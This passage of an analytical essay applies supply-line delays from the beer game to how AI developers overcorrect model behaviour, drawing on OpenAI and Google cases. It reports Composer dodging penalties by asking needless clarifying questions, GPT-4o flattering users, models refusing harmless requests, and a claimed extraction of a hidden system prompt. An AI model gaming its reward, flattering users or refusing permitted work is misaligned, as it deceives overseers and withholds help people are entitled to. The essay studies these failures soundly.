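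This is the biggest difference between the two settings, and it means that users might never encounter an overcorrected model even when the team has lost count of its pending fixes. The team still pays for the wasted training. Rolling back the released model also leaves the pending fixes in place, so the next version may overshoot again if the extra examples remain in the data and the extra line in the prompt.

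Tests also have to cover the right behaviour. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked flattery when it released the GPT-4o update. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe, and that it couldn't find a single root cause. If developers can't tell which change produced a behaviour, they will also struggle to estimate the effect of changes still on the way.

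Unlike players in the beer game, developers can talk to one another, and they have days rather than a couple of minutes to make each decision. Talking should reduce duplicate work between teams. It may help a single team less, since players in the capital-goods game underweighted the supply line even though each worked alone.

### A flaw that changes

Unlike cases of beer in transit, a fix to the reward can go out of date before it arrives. After Cursor dealt with the broken commands, it still had to handle other exploits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues caught this by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and changed the reward. When Cursor trained Composer 2.5 in 2026 with 25 times as many artificial tasks as the previous generation, it again found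 unexpected exploits as the model became more capable.

If a policy has switched to a new exploit, a pending fix for the old one won't reduce the present gap, so the team is right not to subtract it. Someone who later estimated the team's β from its records would get a figure below 1 and might wrongly conclude that the team forgot about the pending fix. Even good records from an AI developer would therefore be hard to interpret.

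### What updating a proxy can guarantee

A reward model is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The usual argument for retraining is that a proxy stays useful if developers keep correcting it and becomes dangerous if they don't. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when that is true.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that covers only some of them. Because resources are limited, the robot eventually takes from the omitted attributes to increase the ones in its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under fairly general conditions, any fixed incomplete goal eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

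In the model, the person then looks at the world at regular intervals and can keep the goal, change it or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, the person can guarantee nothing better than switching the robot off at once, because it might wreck an attribute the goal omits for a tiny gain in the goal. If the robot doesn't waste resources, the person should choose the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, those that add the most value for each unit of resource. Near the current state, any gain in this goal is then also a real gain.

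The guarantee holds only if the robot can't leave that safe neighbourhood before the next update. If the robot moves slower than ε and the person updates the goal every δ units of time, everything within a distance of εδ must be safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the robot must not change the world too quickly for people to react.

In their model, the person sees the present state and the new goal takes effect at once. They don't analyse delays, but their argument suggests what a delay would change. If each new goal took effect two updates late, three intervals would pass between the observation and the end of that goal's use. The safe neighbourhood would then have to reach three times as far, or the robot would have to move a third as fast.

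The paper's example shows how a late update can do harm. A recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so the best state is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose revenue and quality start at 2 and the other two at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. Raising revenue and quality increases the total until all four are equal. If the order to stop comes only after revenue and quality have reached 7, diversity and well-being have fallen to 1 and the total is 16, lower than at the start.

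The person can still turn the system around at that point, but a second late update might carry it too far the other way. If the original goal stayed in place, diversity and well-being would keep falling to their minimum. Delay should therefore cause harmful swings around the target, a weaker claim than the endless decline that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove for a fixed goal. Continual correction can still keep a proxy safe, but the corrections have to be quick compared with how fast the system moves, and the people making them have to allow for what they have already changed.

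### When AI systems make the corrections

AI systems have begun to do some of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had found fixes for all ten alignment failures it tackled without making the trained models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen and on models more than four times larger. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap between the starting model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers' methods.

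Tracking pending fixes matters more when each fix is stronger. If a team in the flattery example removed 20% of the measured gap each week and ignored its pending fixes, it would overshoot by less than a point. At 85% it would overshoot by 34 points, and the swings would then grow. This calculation loosely treats the share of the gap that a method closes as an adjustment rate, but a benchmark score can't go past perfect. Any overshoot would have to show up elsewhere, for example as needless suspicion of honest users.

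Claude reached its result through repeated testing, not by making many fixes before seeing their effects. An automated researcher that sees the effect of each fix before choosing the next has no supply line of pending fixes to overlook. The risk would arise later if several such systems and several human teams worked on the same released model at once. Using a language model as the corrector would not by itself prevent this, since language models also underweighted the supply line in the beer game.

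### Practices worth trying

The table shows how far the forgetful team's model would go past its target after one change to the flattery example.

| Change | Points past the target |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| See each fix one week sooner | 5 |
| Count half of the pending fixes | 4.8 |
| Remove a quarter of the gap each week instead of half | 2.8 |
| See each fix before choosing the next | 0 |
| Count all of the pending fixes | 0 |

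The most direct step is a written record of pending fixes, shared by everyone who can change the model. For each fix, it would give the flaw it targets, the kind of change, the expected effect size, and the version in which the effect should appear. Anyone proposing another fix would first subtract the expected effects of the pending ones from the measured gap. Sterman argues that people would invest in measuring the supply line if they understood its importance. A record that nobody uses would probably fail like the on-screen displays that players ignored, so the subtraction has to be part of the approval.

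Measuring unreleased versions would shorten the delay, since a team can learn what a fix did before users see it. More frequent retraining would also help. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports that performance improves as the interval between retraining rounds shrinks, but that training new models from scratch each time becomes very expensive. Its alternative is to adjust the existing reward model and policy slightly as each batch of comparisons arrives. By the reasoning above, fixes made that way might be more likely to accumulate.

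Teams that can't shorten the delay could make smaller fixes and accept a slower recovery. They could also test all the pending changes together, and measure both the original fault and its opposite. A team that tracks only flattery may take a falling score as progress and miss that the model has started to criticize people for no reason.

Estimating expected effects would be the hardest part of keeping the record, and the first estimates would probably be poor. They would improve if teams compared each one with what the fix did. No one has tested these practices with retraining teams, but a developer could easily run a trial by giving the record to some teams and not others, then comparing how often each group's next fix reverses the last.

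## Published cases of AI developers overcorrecting their models

OpenAI and Google have both published accounts of changing a model's behaviour and then having to change it back. Supply-line underweighting is only one way this can happen. Suppose a model's flattery score is 20 points above target, and after an update users get a model that is 10 points too cold. The developer may have done any of three things:

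- It ignored pending fixes. The team made a 10-point fix three times because the earlier ones hadn't shown up yet.
- It misjudged the target or the measurement. The team made one fix meant to remove 20 points and it removed 30, or the team's tests didn't measure coldness.
- It removed exactly 20 points, but users had meanwhile come to want a model that was 10 points warmer.

Users would make the same complaint in all three cases. To tell them apart, an outsider needs to know when the developer saw the flaw, when it began the fix, when it could measure the effect, and whether it began another fix before then. The table shows what the companies have published on these points for five cases.

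| Case | Flaw seen | Fix begun | Effect measurable | Another fix in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini draws the wrong people | No date | Before launch, no date | Early February 2024 | Unknown |
| GPT-4o flatters users | 27 April 2025 | Same night | 28–29 April 2025 | Yes, on 28 April |
| GPT-5 seems cold | By 15 August 2025 | No date | Mid-August 2025 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.2 Instant refuses too much | After its December 2025 launch | No date | By 26 February 2026 | Possibly, on 10 February |
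| OpenAI's models keep mentioning goblins | November 2025 | March 2026 | Not by 29 April 2026 | Yes, a new instruction |

### Google's images of people

Google's Gemini app could generate images of people for about three weeks in February 2024. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning also affected requests for a specific kind of person or a historical scene, and the results were inaccurate and sometimes offensive. Google switched off images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

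Weaker tuning would have produced fewer wrong historical pictures, but it would also have made pictures of football teams less varied. Google instead needed to limit where the tuning applied, and counting pending fixes more carefully would not have helped with that. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also treated the episode as a failure of testing. Michigan Public (2024) quotes his promise to staff of better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

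Raghavan described a second fault that is harder to classify. Over time, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Accumulated corrections could cause that, but he doesn't say what Google changed or when. His post describes the overshoot but gives no date for turning the feature back on.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out its update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday its staff could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

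The second fix therefore began within a day of the first, leaving little time to measure the first one's effect. This was probably harmless, because restoring an old version removes the new training and can't push the model past where it started. The Sunday instruction could have made the restored model too cold if it had stayed in place, but OpenAI didn't report what happened to it in either of its two accounts. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's hidden prompt and compared it with the one in use after the rollback.

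The original mistake was mostly one of measurement. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Adding new signals can do this even if the main signal stays the same. If the main signal carries half of the total weight, adding a signal with half its weight cuts its share to 40%, and adding a second of the same size cuts it to 33%.

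Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but had no test for flattery. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it.

OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. People may enjoy praise in a brief trial but tire of it within days. If so, their preferences stayed the same and OpenAI measured them too early. A change in what users wanted is a poor explanation for the flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that it had a whole section on the subject.

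### From too warm to too cold, and back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and users found it too reserved and professional. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company made GPT-4o available again to all paying users on 12 August and made GPT-5's default personality warmer on 15 August. The new version added small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery over the previous personality.

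GPT-5 might have been cold because OpenAI had overcorrected for the flattery seen in April. Between April and GPT-5's release, the company said it would train its models away from flattery, which could also remove warmth. A team that tested only for flattery would then think the model was on target. Several anti-flattery fixes adding up could have had the same effect, and outsiders couldn't tell the two explanations apart. OpenAI hasn't said which of its fixes went into GPT-5 or how strong they were, and it hasn't attributed the coldness to them, so the cause can't be determined from the published accounts.

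The complaints may also have come from different users, rather than from the same users changing their minds. OpenAI said in April that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Suppose half of them want a warm model and half want a plain one. Either default leaves half unhappy, and a developer who always moves towards the people complaining will swing back and forth even with a β of 1. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have seen the problem this way. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes him saying that the real solution was to let users customize ChatGPT's style much more.

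The table lists further changes of tone recorded in OpenAI's ChatGPT log and *Model Release Notes*. The last column is an interpretation of entries that are often only a sentence or two long.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | GPT-4o more enthusiastic, with more emojis | Warmer |
| 27 March 2025 | GPT-4o more concise, with fewer emojis | Cooler |
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o "more proactive", and in practice flattering | Warmer |
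| 29 April 2025 | GPT-4o update reversed | Cooler |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 launched, and users find it reserved | Cooler |
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 made warmer | Warmer |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant warmer by default | Warmer |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational | Warmer |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded" | Cooler |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant less overbearing | Cooler |

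The direction of the changes reversed five times in 13 months, but this count alone isn't evidence of oscillation, because ten changes in random directions would reverse 4.5 times on average. The changes also differ in kind, since an emoji and a supportive remark may come from different parts of training.

OpenAI's changes between August and November 2025 look most like a case of ignoring a fix that was still taking effect. Users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI made it warmer. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced a model that was warmer by default. Users then complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI may have corrected twice for the same complaint and overshot.

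OpenAI had plenty of time to see the effect of the August change before it released GPT-5.1 in November, but it hasn't published when it decided how warm to make the model. If it decided before it could measure the August change, it may have corrected for the same gap twice. If it decided afterwards, it may have found that the August change, which it had called subtle, wasn't enough. The interval was even shorter in early 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant three weeks after its February update to GPT-5.2 Instant. Work on the new model had probably already begun by then, but the model may have replaced the February fix instead of adding to it.

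### Refusing too much, then a little less safely

In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged feedback that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely and sounded preachy on sensitive topics. In one example, a user asks for help calculating an arrow's path in very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant begins with a long explanation that it can't help anyone hit a real target, while GPT-5.3 Instant asks about the bow and the distance and gives a sample calculation.

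OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that, on average, GPT-5.3 Instant did better than GPT-5.1 Instant but worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on tests of disallowed content. The model did worse than both on sexual content, and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm.

The three results show a rise followed by a partial fall, which fits a shrinking oscillation but also fits a developer searching sensibly for a balance. They also measure only one side of the trade-off. The score is the share of replies that don't break OpenAI's rules, so a model that refused every question could score 100%. OpenAI's announcement gives examples of excessive refusals but no refusal rate for either model. If the company had relied on the safety score alone, it would have mistaken growing caution for progress.

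The safety measurements also conflict. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on self-harm in the prepared tests, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. The company launched the model and said it would investigate the difference. Until it explains the difference, nobody can say how much the model's handling of self-harm changed or whether it changed too much.

An earlier fix may have contributed to the preachiness. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October 2025, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that improved how ChatGPT responded to people in distress. Unsatisfactory replies fell by 65–80%. Two months later, GPT-5.2 Instant's reply to a user who asked about dating in San Francisco included "you're not broken". OpenAI later called that line unnecessary and said the model could make unwarranted assumptions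 about people's emotions. The earlier training may have led the model to treat other users as if they were in distress, but OpenAI hasn't made that connection.

OpenAI also changed its target. It revised the Model Spec in September 2025 to encourage safe, partial answers instead of flat refusals, and again in October to expand the guidance on mental health. Some of the movement between models may therefore have been deliberate. The evidence best fits the explanation that the balance was badly measured, but it doesn't rule out overlapping fixes.

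### Goblins

The clearest example of a fix still in the pipeline concerns ChatGPT's habit of using the words "goblin" and "gremlin." After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of these words had risen by 175% and 52%, respectively. The increases didn't look alarming, and OpenAI doesn't report a fix at that point. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI then traced the cause.

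ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward signal for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that signal gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them.

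The habit then spread. OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's answers also became training examples for later models, which reinforced the habit. The habit came mostly from a badly aimed reward and had little to do with what users wanted.

In March OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, immediately noticed the goblins, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. OpenAI published its account on 29 April, about six weeks after it began changing its training, and named no released model that had trained entirely without the faulty signal.

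This is a supply line, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have ignored it. The March fix came too late for GPT-5.5, so subtracting its expected effect from GPT-5.5's gap would have been a mistake, and adding the instruction as a second fix was reasonable. The two fixes would overlap only if OpenAI kept the instruction for a later model that no longer had the habit, and the coding tool would then avoid mentioning goblins. OpenAI also published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

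### What the published accounts leave out

These cases show that developers do push models too far and sometimes start a second fix before they can measure the first, but they can't show how often this happens. If a developer makes 100 corrections a year, five overshoot, and it publicly explains three of those, readers see only three corrections, all of which went wrong. Bray and Mendelson's warning about case studies of the bullwhip effect also applies here, because nobody has a reason to write about corrections that work.

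The short entries in the public logs are less selective but much less detailed. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI told users that GPT-4o was better at guiding conversations, but didn't mention the new signal based on users' ratings. The company later admitted that it had put too little information in its notes. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The version was meant to improve the length of replies, but automated monitoring had found more flagged content. The one-sentence entry doesn't give the cause.

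In some cases OpenAI itself may not have had the missing numbers. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes in detail was still a research problem.

The companies also diagnosed the causes themselves. OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o release on missing tests, and its evidence is persuasive. But a retraining team that had lost count of its pending fixes might not know it, and could honestly blame something else, as the beer game players blamed their customers. Outsiders can't check, because none of the five accounts lists the fixes under way on a given date.

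### The data needed to estimate β

A developer could release enough information to settle the matter without publishing its training data or reward weights. The ordering rule from the beer game becomes:

size of new fix = α × (measured gap − β × expected effect of pending fixes)

If a team starts 20 points above its flattery target and makes a 10-point fix in week 1, when nothing is pending, its α is 0.5. In week 2 the measured gap is still 20, and 10 points of correction are pending. Another 10-point fix would mean a β of 0, an 8-point fix would mean 0.4, and a 5-point fix would mean 1. Users have the same model in both weeks, so nobody could work out β from the released versions.

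A shared record of pending fixes and their expected effects would supply part of the data. To estimate β, the team would also have to log the following for every decision, including decisions not to act:

- the score the team was looking at, on a test that stayed the same, and the score it was aiming for
- the date and intended size of the new fix
- the effect each fix had when it arrived, and whether it carried over to the next version

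The team would have to write down the expected effects beforehand, since the result would influence any later estimates. The log could then be used to distinguish the three explanations. If the team subtracted its pending fixes from the next correction but they proved twice as strong as expected, it had misjudged its measurements. If its target moved between decisions, it was responding to a change in what it or its users wanted. If the target stayed put and the fixes had their expected effects, but the team kept ordering more as though nothing were pending, it had ignored its supply line.

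Two weeks are enough only in an example without noise. Sterman had about 36 weekly orders from each player and still couldn't distinguish 15 of his 40 estimates of β from zero. A record of releases would take about seven years to reach 36 entries at the pace of GPT-4o's major updates. A log of internal decisions would grow much faster, because developers test many small adjustments for each release. Pooling logs from several teams would help further, if the logs also covered corrections that went smoothly.

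Urgency would still make β look too low, as in the beer game, because an embarrassing flaw can prompt many fixes in a row. An accidental delay, such as a computing shortage that held up one fix by a week, would leave the team facing a similar gap with more fixes pending than usual, for a reason unrelated to the flaw. Comparing its decision that week with its decisions in ordinary weeks would give a cleaner estimate of β.

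Developers may not want competitors to see their plans, even as a list of sizes and dates. An outside auditor could read the log in confidence and publish only β, its margin of error and the number of decisions used to estimate it.
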